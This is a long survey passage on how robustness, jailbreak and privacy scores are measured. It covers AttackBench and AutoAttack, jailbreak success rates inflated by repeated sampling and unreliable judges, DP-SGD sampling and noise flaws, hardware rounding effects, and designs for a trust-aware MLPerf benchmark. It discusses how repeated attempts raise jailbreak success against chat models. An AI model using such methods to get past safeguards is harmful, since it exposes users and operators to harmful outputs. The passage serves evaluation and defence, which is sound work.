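Two scores for the same attack may not be comparable, because different programs can run it differently. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame inconsistent robustness tests on different models and metrics, rewritten attacks that nobody checked against the original code, and unequal amounts of computation. They describe AttackBench, which ranks attacks instead of models.

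Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. The procedure is:

1. Give each attack up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes. A faster chip therefore gets no extra attempts.
2. Record the smallest change that fooled the model on each image, even if the attack later moved on to a worse one.
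3. For each image, take the smallest change that any of the attacks found. Together these form an imaginary best attack.
4. Plot how robust accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, both for the real attack and for the best one, and measure the area under each curve.
5. Compute the attack's optimality, then average it over all the models.

optimality = (box − area for this attack) / (box − area for the best attack)

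The box is the model's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the size of change at which the best attack fools it on every image. Suppose a model gets both of two test images right, and the best attack fools it with a change of size 2 on one and size 4 on the other. The box is 1 × 4 = 4. Robust accuracy under the best attack is 100% up to size 2 and 50% from there to size 4, which gives an area of 3. If another attack needs changes of 3 and 4, its area is 3.5. Its optimality is (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 3), or 50%.

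In tests on CIFAR-10 that limited the sum of all pixel changes, APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library. The ART version started each search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes. With more passes, the same code might do much better.

On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the original code had an optimality of only 39.1%, compared with 97.0% for the version in the AdvLib library. The two versions use different losses by default. Choosing the original code is therefore not a safe rule either.

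These gaps are differences in optimality, not robust accuracy, so they don't show how many points a model's score would change. But a weaker implementation would fool the model less often and make it look more robust. If a benchmark's rules specified only the attack, a submitter could raise its score within the rules by picking a weak implementation.

No attack reached 100% optimality on average, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks. AttackBench measures optimality relative to the best of the attacks tested, so a new attack could lower every existing score.

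### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test like AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model and needs no tuning, so anyone can repeat it. It can also be demanding. Croce and colleagues report that it gave lower scores than the original publications had reported for almost all the models they tested.

An adaptive tester studies a particular defence and designs an attack to get around it. RobustBench describes this work as very useful but slow, and says it "cannot be standardized by definition". If an expert fails to break one model in a week and a student breaks another in an afternoon, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models.

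But real attackers adapt. The model in sixteenth place on the leaderboard scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its developers had built it from another model on the leaderboard, and when testers tried altered images that fooled the earlier model on the new one, the score fell to 64.20%. A developer can also train against a fixed test, or build many versions and publish the one that happens to score best.

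The two kinds of test agree closely for most models on the leaderboard. Only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models have a lowest known score more than a point below their AutoAttack score. This supports using the fixed test, but the leaderboard doesn't show how hard anyone tried to break the other 94, and its entry rules exclude many of the defences whose robustness AutoAttack is most likely to overestimate.

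An adaptive test by a defence's own developers isn't enough to show that the defence is robust. Croce and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr and others, who broke many defences that had passed such tests. The developers may not have tried hard enough, or may have missed an attack that an outsider would think of.

The test a buyer needs depends on what they are deciding. A fixed test is probably enough to compare the robustness of two servers running the same weights, unless rounding on one of them hides the gradients. A buyer choosing between two defences also needs adaptive test results, because a defence can pass the fixed test by exploiting the test's weaknesses.

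### Attack success rates for language models

For chat models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful reply. As with images, a low rate may mean the attack was weak. But the rate can also be too high, since the judge may count a useless or harmless reply as a success.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same thing. They found that jailbreak studies often compare rates that don't meet this standard, much as if a medical researcher compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

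One problem is the set of requests. If many of them are harmless, a high score may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions. In an earlier study, models complied with 31% to 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category.

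The number of attempts can change a score even more. Most studies count a request as a success if any one of K replies is harmful. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, then:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 392. In one published comparison, one method had 392 replies per request to choose from and the other had one, so their success rates of 89% and 31% can't be compared directly.

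Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works by itself. They sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, sampling 50 replies to each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the 5-point gap means little, but most of the other methods scored below 60%.

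A single-attempt success rate also can't predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Suppose model A always gives a harmful reply to 10 of 100 requests and never to the others, while model B has a 10% chance of giving one on each attempt at any request. Both score 10% on one attempt. After 50 attempts per request, A still scores 10% but B scores 99.5%. A benchmark could show this difference by reporting the success rate for several numbers of attempts.

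Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. One method led another by 32 points under the original settings. After they changed how many replies each method could use and how each divided its search, the first method trailed by 50 points. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

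Reporting only an attack's best setting can hide failures too. Suppose one setting succeeds on requests 1 to 30 of 100 and another on requests 21 to 50. Each succeeds on 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 50%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in two families of attack and recommends reporting results across settings.

### How much the judge changes the score

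Nguyen and colleagues judged replies with a check for common refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a large language model given written criteria. The phrase check counted any reply without such a phrase as a successful attack. On 50 requests to each of three small open models, one family of attacks scored 96.0% under the phrase check, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. It ranked first of eight under the first two methods and last under the third. Many of the replies only restated the request, without refusing it or providing any help.

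The choice of judge matters even more when there are many attempts. All three judges found that Llama 2 7B gave no harmful replies to the 50 unaltered requests on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, while an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Wrong verdicts also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100.

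For a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors:

expected score = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the expected score is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, its expected score is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the 14-point difference.

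AILuminate's jailbreak test may have the same problem, because its automated evaluator also makes errors. Comparing scores with and without the attack removes the error only if the evaluator is equally accurate on both sets of replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. For one judge, the AUC on replies from one model ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

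These figures probably make the judges look worse than they would on a full set of replies, because the human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals, but the harder cases that remained are the ones that determine an attack success rate.

One proposed correction is to multiply an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and the judge's precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one test, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction is approximate because it leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed.

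### What a robustness score has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues each recommend what studies of language models should report. Together with the evidence from image classifiers, their advice suggests that a comparable score has to state:

- the exact version of the model, its number format, any filters around it and the settings it uses to generate replies
- the test images or requests, how many there are and how the tester chose them
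- what the attacker knows and may change, including any limit on the size of the change
- the attack, the software version, the loss, the number of restarts and any other settings
- the budget, in passes through the model or replies per request, along with the stopping rule and any help from other models
- whether the tester adapted the attack to the defence
- what counts as a success, and whether the score counts individual replies or requests with at least one success
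- the judge's version and its error rates for each model and attack, checked against human labels
- the result on unaltered inputs, with the same number of attempts for language models
- how much the score varies when the tester repeats the whole procedure
- whether the score is an upper limit from an attack or a lower limit from a proof

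## Why the same test gives different results on different hardware and software

Two companies can use the same model, noise level and attack settings and still publish different scores, or publish the same score when their systems give unequal protection. Some of these discrepancies come from rounding, which varies between chips, and others from shortcuts that suit one type of chip or software better than another.

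### Sampling and shuffling in private training

The usual calculation of ε assumes Poisson sampling, which puts each record in each batch independently with the same probability. If a dataset has 50,000 records and the probability is 1%, the average batch has 500 records, and about two-thirds of batches have between 478 and 522. Over 100 steps, each record enters one batch on average, but about 37% of records enter none.

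The varying batch sizes also cause problems outside JAX. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) explain that TensorFlow also has to rebuild part of the program when the size changes, and that Google's TPU chips require fixed sizes for every operation. When several chips share a batch, its size often has to be divisible by the number of chips. Poisson sampling also has to fetch records from all over the dataset, which is slow if the data doesn't fit in memory.

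*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations therefore still shuffle the data. Developers often report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway. Opacus is an exception because it offers real Poisson sampling. But Opacus runs on PyTorch, and TPU users often work in JAX, so a company's choice of chip can affect whether its published ε is correct.

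Chua and colleagues calculated how wrong that ε can be for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, going through the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection.

The gap arises because an attacker can sometimes tell which batch contains the target record when all batches are the same size. Suppose every other record adds −1 to its batch's total and the target adds +1. In batches of 100, an ordinary batch totals −100 and the target's batch totals −98. If the developer blanks out the target so that it adds 0, its batch totals −99 and still differs from the rest. DP-SGD's noise obscures these totals, but the attacker knows that exactly one batch is unusual and only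 has to decide whether its total is −98 or −99. With Poisson sampling, the target doesn't take another record's place, so blanking it out leaves its batch looking like any other.

This is a worst case, with unfavourable data and an attacker who sees the noisy result of every step. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited real training runs in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* and found leakage of up to four times the reported ε. For a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1.0, the audit gave a lower limit of 3.46 with batches of 100, which contradicts the reported guarantee. With batches of 1,000, the lower limit was 0.96, which is consistent with it. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and fairly powerful attackers.

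Some code shuffles less thoroughly, for example by forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order. Annamalai and colleagues found that with this method, the actual ε was at least 1.0 when the reported ε was 0.1. This method or a similar one appeared in 2.6% of the public code repositories they checked, although that code was for ordinary training.

Like Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) combine correct sampling with fixed batch sizes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, they set a maximum size, fill smaller batches with zero-weight dummy records, and drop records at random from larger ones. Dropping records weakens the guarantee slightly. By their formula, an average batch of 1,000 with a maximum of 1,300 adds less than 10⁻¹² to δ over 10,000 steps at ε = 5. With that maximum, the chip processes 30% more records than it needs to, but for an average batch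 of 65,536 a margin of about 4% is enough.

On a dataset of about 46 million online ads, this method and shuffling gave similar accuracy with the same noise. Shuffling isn't always the weaker choice, because at large values of ε, Poisson sampling needed more noise than the researchers estimated for shuffling.

A newer method, random allocation, uses each record in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) cites an analysis in which random allocation gave slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling with the same noise in nearly all settings. Batch sizes still vary, so the software has to pad them.

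The published ε for any private run also depends on the accounting method. For the σ = 0.5 run with Poisson sampling, one standard method gives an upper limit of 3.43 and a more precise one gives 1.96. Kandakatla used the less precise method in the trust tax study, so the more precise one would probably give a smaller ε for the same models.

### Random numbers and rounding in the noise

Differential privacy works only if attackers can't predict the noise it adds. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) therefore calls for generating the noise and choosing the batches with a cryptographically secure generator, whose output is infeasible to predict.

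Few libraries follow this advice by default. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reports that TensorFlow Privacy's DP-SGD and JAX Privacy offer no secure generator. Opacus offers one but leaves it off by default because it is slower, and the add-on it depends on has had no update since 2021. Kandakatla reports using a secure generator, so the DP-SGD times in the trust tax study include a slowdown that a default Opacus run would avoid. PyTorch also uses different generators on CPUs and GPUs, so the same seed can produce different noise on each.

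Prabhu and colleagues found that privacy audits don't detect an insecure generator. Audits test the distribution of the outputs, and predictable noise can have exactly the right distribution.

Publishing the seed lets reviewers repeat a run, but it also lets anyone work out the noise. This does no harm when the training data is public, but a hospital that copied the published settings, including the seed, to train on its own patients' scans would lose the privacy guarantee.

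Rounding can reveal the value that the noise is meant to hide. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds noise to a true value of either 0 or 1. If the true value is 0, the output can be 0.01234. If it is 1, the noise has to be about −0.9877, which this computer stores to only four decimal places. The output can then be 0.0123 or 0.0124 but not 0.01234, so an output of 0.01234 reveals that the true value is 0. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) found that, at one common noise setting, about 25% of outputs from three privacy libraries revealed the input this way.

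*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) describes a related attack on DP-SGD in Opacus that could tell whether a batch contained a particular record, with a success rate of up to 92.56%. The rate depended on how a library generates Gaussian noise, and was higher for a method that produces one value at a time than for methods that produce two. The attacker has to see the noisy gradients, as the central server does in federated learning, so the result is weak evidence about what someone who can only query the finished model could learn. Opacus's developers proposed a fix after the researchers reported the problem.

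Replacing Gaussian noise with whole-number noise avoids this rounding problem but causes other problems. In two libraries that Jin and colleagues tested, the time needed to generate the noise revealed its size. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that many privacy calculations for DP-SGD apply only to Gaussian noise, so developers who switch have to redo them.

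### Attacks on systems that don't supply gradients

PGD needs gradients. Some inference chips and quantized models can't supply them, and a remote service usually returns only its answer. If the service also returns scores, a tester can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the scores change. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single estimate takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image.

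Another option is to prepare the attacked images on a GPU and send the same ones to every machine. This takes less compute, but it can overstate the robustness of machines whose arithmetic differs from the GPU's. Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, so the image barely crosses the decision boundary. A small rounding difference on another chip can move it back, so the attack fails even though a new attack on that chip would succeed. PGD usually pushes images further past the boundary, so its images should transfer more reliably.

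Square Attack works on any system that returns scores, but it generally needs many more queries than attacks that use gradients. Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% on a GPU under PGD and 68% on an inference chip under Square Attack. The 8-point difference could be due entirely to Square Attack being weaker. To compare the two chips, the tester would have to run Square Attack on both.

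The attack's budget can distort results as well. Suppose each query has an independent 0.2% chance of fooling the model, one chip answers 10,000 queries per second and another answers 2,000. This is how often the attack succeeds on each image:

| Budget per image | Faster chip | Slower chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 86% | 33% |
| 500 queries | 63% | 63% |

With a time limit, the faster chip looks much less robust, even though both chips run the same model. Limiting the number of queries instead removes this effect. A time limit is still useful for estimating how much damage someone could do in an hour of access to a live service, which depends on the service's speed and any cap on queries as well as on the model.

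### Rounding differences between chips and libraries

Two chips rarely do exactly the same arithmetic. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that different GPUs group such sums differently and can therefore give the same input different labels. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes similar differences on a single GPU to batch size.

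In language models, one changed token can alter everything that follows. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes tests of 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, so each model's answers should have been identical across all 12. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem.

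The effect on a score depends heavily on the size of the test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied across settings. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on two GPUs, the standard deviation was 5.78 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.61 points on MATH500. MATH500 has 500 problems, while AIME 2024 has just 30, so each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. A jailbreak test with 50 requests could be similarly unstable.

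Software can keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation*, one such method slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and its results still depend on the type of GPU.

For image classifiers, the changes mostly occur near the decision boundary. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted the same models with four programs that prepare models for phones and other devices. When the 8-bit conversion preserved accuracy, a small margin between the top two classes predicted well which images would change label. When the conversion was faulty and changed most labels, the margin no longer helped. Two of the converters use similar low-level code, and they changed the labels of the same images about 32 times as often as expected by chance.

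Changes near the boundary largely cancel out in an average. If two chips disagree on 100 of 10,000 attacked images, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either chip, their robust accuracy will typically differ by about 0.1 points.

Small margins don't explain every change. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compared AlphaFold 3's protein structure predictions on several chips. The margin was at or above the median in 14 of the 54 cases where the top prediction changed between two generations of Google's TPU, and in 23 of the 62 where it changed between a TPU and an NVIDIA GPU. AlphaFold 3 builds each structure through a long series of random steps, so small errors probably have more chance to grow than in a classifier.

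Certified robustness is more fragile, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial examples that rounding made possible inside the supposedly safe range around ordinary test images. As a remedy, it proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number. The proof also has to cover the program that will run the model, because different inference programs make different rounding errors, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out.

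For membership scores, the number format may matter more than the chip. LiRA converts a model's confidence p into the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 6.9 for p = 0.999 and 9.2 for p = 0.9999. BF16 has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so it rounds both confidences to 1 and makes both scores infinite. Models are often this confident about their training records, so a tester who stored confidences in BF16 would lose much of the evidence. Ordinary rounding differences between chips should do less harm. If they added random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to scores with a standard deviation of 1, the scores' spread would grow by only 0.5%.

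Rounding also limits how closely a reviewer can check a submission by repeating the training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) measured the error from recomputing the training of a small image classifier. The error was about 10⁻⁸ with 32-bit numbers and as large as 10⁻⁵ with BF16, so a reviewer would need a different tolerance for each number format.

### How many runs it takes to separate two systems

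Training times and scores also vary from run to run on the same machine. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between the average training times of two machines, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs needed on each machine is about:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / Δ²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. If private training averages 100 minutes on one machine and 97 on the other, and s is 5 minutes, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 9, or about 44 runs per machine. Together, the runs would take six days of machine time. A difference of 10 minutes would need only about six runs per machine, after a correction for small samples. With three runs per machine, the tester could reliably detect only differences of about 15 minutes or more.

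Kandakatla averaged three runs with different seeds but didn't publish how much they varied. A slowdown of 3.55 times is too large to be due to chance, but readers can't tell how precise that figure is, or whether two machines with slowdowns of 3.4 and 3.6 times really differ.

Obiefuna and colleagues also used three runs and a statistical test corrected for multiple comparisons, but they report a fixed seed of 42 for all experiments. If the three runs shared that seed, their spread would reflect only small variations in the machine, not how much the result depends on the random starting parameters and privacy noise.

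### Power readings taken once per training step

Kandakatla took one power reading in each training step, which can distort the energy figures. Power use varies within a step, and a reading at the same point in every step always measures the same part.

The step times that Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues measured on an A100 show how large the error could be. We assume that the GPU draws 300 watts during the forward pass and an ordinary backward pass, 200 watts during a private backward pass because it spends more time waiting for memory, and 150 watts while clipping gradients and updating parameters. For the last row of the table, we also assume that the software takes its reading during the update.

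| Per training step | Ordinary | Private | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.28 seconds | 0.91 seconds | 3.2 |
| Actual energy | 79 joules | 186 joules | 2.3 |
| Energy estimated from one reading | 42 joules | 136 joules | 3.2 |

The readings suggest that the GPU draws a constant 150 watts, so the estimated energy ratio equals the time ratio. A reading error like this could explain why the trust tax study's time and energy ratios for PGD were identical, but so could a GPU that really drew the same power in both runs. The identical ratios are therefore weak evidence about how busy the GPU was.

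Readings at short, regular intervals would avoid the problem, as long as the GPU's sensor updates often enough. An external meter like those MLPerf uses would also avoid it.

### Data splits and attacks in distributed learning

Results in federated learning depend on how the tester divides the data among the participants. A common method draws each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. For brain scans with four possible diagnoses, each diagnosis makes up 25% of a hospital's scans on average. The standard deviation of that share is about 7 percentage points when α = 10 and 37 when α = 0.1.

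Obiefuna and colleagues used α = 0.1 with three simulated hospitals. At that setting, a hospital might get almost only healthy patients in one random draw and almost none in the next. Two testers who both report α = 0.1 may therefore have run very different tests, unless they also share the list of which record went to which hospital.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard data splits and public sets of attacks. It also calls for researchers to report how they split the data and how uneven the split was. The split can change how well a defence works. Many defences against malicious participants reject updates that differ greatly from the rest. When the participants are hospitals with very different patients, honest updates also differ greatly, so a harmful one is harder to spot. Two studies that split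 the data differently could therefore test the same defence against the same attack and reach opposite conclusions.

On real devices, hardware also affects whose data trains the model. Slow processors, weak connections and low batteries cause participants to drop out. If the server waits 30 seconds for each phone's update, people with older phones may never contribute, and running the same test on faster phones would train the model on data from a different group of people.

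## Designs for a benchmark that includes privacy and robustness

Nobody seems to have written complete rules for a trust-aware benchmark, meaning a performance benchmark that also measures privacy leakage and adversarial robustness or sets limits on them. Researchers have proposed parts of one, including a place for it within MLPerf, a list of figures to report, and software for testing several defences together.

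### Existing proposals

Kandakatla calls for a "Trust" track within established benchmarks but doesn't say what its rules would be. The trust tax study offers a partial starting point because its code and configuration files are public, so others could run the same three tasks on newer chips. Kandakatla also suggests mapping how accuracy, privacy and cost change together as developers adjust training settings.

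Allouah and colleagues are more specific. They want every defence to come with three groups of figures in the same table:

- privacy: ε and δ, and the success of a membership inference attack
- robustness: the share of malicious participants the system can tolerate, or the success rate of a stated attack
- efficiency: training time, the data each participant sends per round, and the accuracy lost compared with an undefended model

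Their example is a federated language model with ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁶ and "5% membership inference accuracy". It tolerates 1% malicious participants with at most a 10% drop in accuracy, trains within four hours, and loses less than 2% of its accuracy to privacy protection. The membership figure can't be meant literally, because an attacker who guesses at random is right half the time when half the records are members. It could mean the attacker's advantage over guessing or the share of members identified at some false positive rate. These are very different results, so a joint table needs exact definitions as well as the right columns.

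The same paper proposes a five-part form for describing a threat model. In its example, the attacker controls up to 5% of participants, who coordinate fully. The central server follows the protocol but may try to learn from the data it receives. Accuracy may fall by up to 10%, and the test covers 100 rounds with 10,000 users whose data is similar. Customers would see a shorter version, a "trust label" that lists the system's formally validated properties and what it gives up to have them.

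Dang and colleagues want researchers in distributed learning to also report energy use, memory use, delay and differences in accuracy between participants. They call for public attack suites and standard data splits, which would let two research groups run the same test.

Customers often need several protections at once. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examines whether defences against different threats work together. Its software packages each defence in a container with everything it needs to run, then applies the defences in different combinations and orders. The software flags a conflict when a combination worsens accuracy or a defence's own score by more than 2%.

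In tests on CIFAR-10 photos with a small ResNet, eight of the 15 pairs of defences compared with earlier research conflicted. Adversarial training conflicted with a privacy defence applied at deployment, and private training conflicted with a robustness defence applied afterwards. Private training did not conflict with defences against poisoned data. A benchmark that tested privacy on one model and robustness on another could therefore suggest a combination of the two that no single model achieves.

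Sharma and colleagues also found that much of the research code was unusable. Of the 35 defences they started with, 11 had no public code. Of the 20 that had official code and were suited to image data, six had bugs that nobody could fix. A consortium that wanted to turn published defences into reference implementations would have to rewrite many of them.

### Four possible benchmarks

These proposals could lead to four rather different benchmarks, each of which would change MLPerf's rules in a different place.

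| Design | What a submitter runs | Rule that has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation check | The usual inference test, with attacks and cache tests added | The accuracy check needs extra pass marks |
| Protected time to train | A private or robust version of an existing training task | The closed division's rules on the optimiser, data handling and quality target |
| Trust track | New tasks with protections built in | None in the existing benchmarks, but the track needs its own rules |
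| Profile | One configuration through speed, privacy and robustness tests | The results table needs new columns, all from the same configuration |

### Checking that a fast system keeps the model's properties

A preservation check would show whether quantization, caching or other optimisations had made a system less robust or more likely to leak private data than the reference model. MLPerf already requires most inference submissions to keep 99% of the reference model's accuracy, and it could apply the same rule to refusals. If the reference model refused 90% of a set of harmful requests, a submission would have to refuse at least 89.1%.

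Based on Kaya's results, a test needs an estimated 6,400 prompts to detect a change of 1 point. If the first 200 tokens of each reply are enough to judge it, a server producing 10,000 tokens per second can generate the required 1.28 million tokens in about two minutes. MLCommons would then run the same judge on every submitter's replies.

A cache test would be just as quick. The load generator would pretend to be two customers:

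1. Customer A sends a long random prompt.
2. Customer B sends the same prompt, followed by a new random prompt of the same length.
3. The load generator repeats this 100 times with fresh prompts and compares the delays before B's two replies.

If customers A and B share a cache, B gets a much faster reply when sending a prompt that A has already sent. The whole test would last about ten minutes for prompts that take two seconds to process from scratch.

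The obvious way for a submitter to cheat is to make the system behave differently during the check. A server could send suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate copy of the model, or separate customers' caches only when it detects the cache test. MLPerf could prevent both by including some harmful requests in the timed run and by having the load generator send requests as several customers throughout. The published speed would then reflect the slowdown from separating customers' caches. A submitter could also pass by refusing almost every request, so the test would need to include harmless requests as well.

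Repeated attempts are harder to prevent. If a rounding method that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a submitter that tries ten such methods has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Limiting each submitter to one official attempt would help, as long as MLCommons ran the official test on requests the submitter hadn't seen.

A pass would mean only that the system was about as safe as the reference model. If that model complied with nearly every harmful request, nearly every submission would pass. This design needs the fewest resources of the four, and it fits MLPerf's purpose best because it measures how the submitter's hardware and software affected the model.

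### Timing private or robust training

Protected time to train would measure what the hospital needs to know, which is how long each machine takes to train a usable scan model at ε = 3. MLCommons would publish a DP-SGD version of an existing task, with the clipping norm, noise and sampling method fixed, and submitters would time training until the model reached a target accuracy. They could use any faster method that gives mathematically equivalent results, such as ghost clipping. Clipping each layer separately, as FlashDP does, would be allowed only if the reference implementation did it too.

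Most ways to game this benchmark weaken the protection where the accuracy check can't detect it. A submitter could shuffle its data and report the ε for Poisson sampling, or add slightly too little noise. It could also try 50 settings and submit only the best run. All 50 runs use the same records, so choosing between them can reveal more than the winning run's ε accounts for. With a public dataset this harms nobody, but a hospital that repeated the process on its own patients' records would get a weaker guarantee than it expected. Fixing most of the settings in advance would largely remove the problem.

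For adversarial training, the benchmark would measure the time taken to reach a robust accuracy target, and the choice of attack would matter as much as the target. For example, Kandakatla's image model would meet a 60% target under the ten-step attack used to train it but would probably miss it under AutoAttack.

Checking robust accuracy also adds to the measured training time, because MLPerf includes accuracy checks in it. A 20-step attack on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images takes about as much computation as four epochs of ordinary training. Running it after every epoch of ten-step adversarial training would make the run about 36% longer. A sensible rule would be to attack 1,000 images during training, which adds less than 4%, and to run the full attack after timing ends. The result wouldn't count if the finished model missed the target on the full attack.

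### A separate trust track

A trust track could include tasks that have no equivalent among MLPerf's ordinary tasks. One could be fine-tuning a language model on private messages at a fixed ε. Another could be serving a chatbot with its guard model switched on, so that customers could see speed and protection together. Since some defences conflict, at least one task should require the same model to be both private and robust.

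A separate trust track could leave the existing benchmarks as they are, so this design would be the easiest for MLPerf's current submitters to accept. But companies could easily ignore the track and would enter only if they expected to look good. Participation could be as low as it has been for MLPerf's power measurements in training. Kandakatla calls AILuminate an afterthought because it is separate from the speed benchmarks, and the same criticism would apply to a trust track with few entrants.

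The choice of tasks could distort results even if every submitter were honest. For example, the slowdown on Kandakatla's tiny sales model is a poor guide to the slowdown from training a large model privately. If the track contained only small tasks, companies would tune their software for those. MLCommons would therefore need larger models, a reference implementation for each task and people to maintain them, which makes this the most expensive design to set up.

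### A profile with no total score

A profile would show a single system's speed, energy use, ε, membership attack results and robust accuracy side by side. This would extend MLPerf's practice of publishing a separate time for each task with no overall score. Reporting several results also makes sense because each test has limits. At a 2021 workshop, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that many fairly reliable tests of a system were better than a few very reliable ones, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*.

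There is a theoretical argument for showing the properties separately. Allouah and colleagues describe a lower limit on error when n participants estimate an average together, a share η of them may be malicious, and nobody trusts the server with their data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error is at least:

η/ε² + d/(ε²n) + ηG²

Here d is the number of values each participant sends and G² measures how much honest participants' data differs. If ε falls from 2 to 1, the first term becomes four times as large. To offset that increase, the share of malicious participants would have to fall from, say, 4% to 1%. No algorithm can avoid this tradeoff, so if a benchmark set strict thresholds for privacy, robustness and accuracy, it might be impossible for any entry to meet them all.

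The result applies only to this demanding form of privacy, in which each participant adds noise before sending anything, and to malicious participants rather than altered inputs. It therefore doesn't show that DP-SGD and PGD adversarial training are incompatible, but it does support including a table that shows how much of one property a developer gave up for another.

A company could game a profile by measuring each column on a different version of its system, such as a chatbot with the guard off for the speed test and on for the safety test. The rules would have to require the same configuration for every figure, identified by a digital fingerprint of the model file and a list of settings. Companies could also leave out bad results, so a missing figure should be marked "not measured" instead of left blank.

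Profiles would take a lot of computing time if every submitter ran every test. LiRA's 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 26 hours to train, and private versions would take about 92 hours at Kandakatla's 3.55-fold slowdown. In the closed division, everyone would train the same model in the same way, so MLCommons could train one set of shadow models and use it for all submissions. In the open division, each new training method would need its own set.

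### A sample specification for private image training

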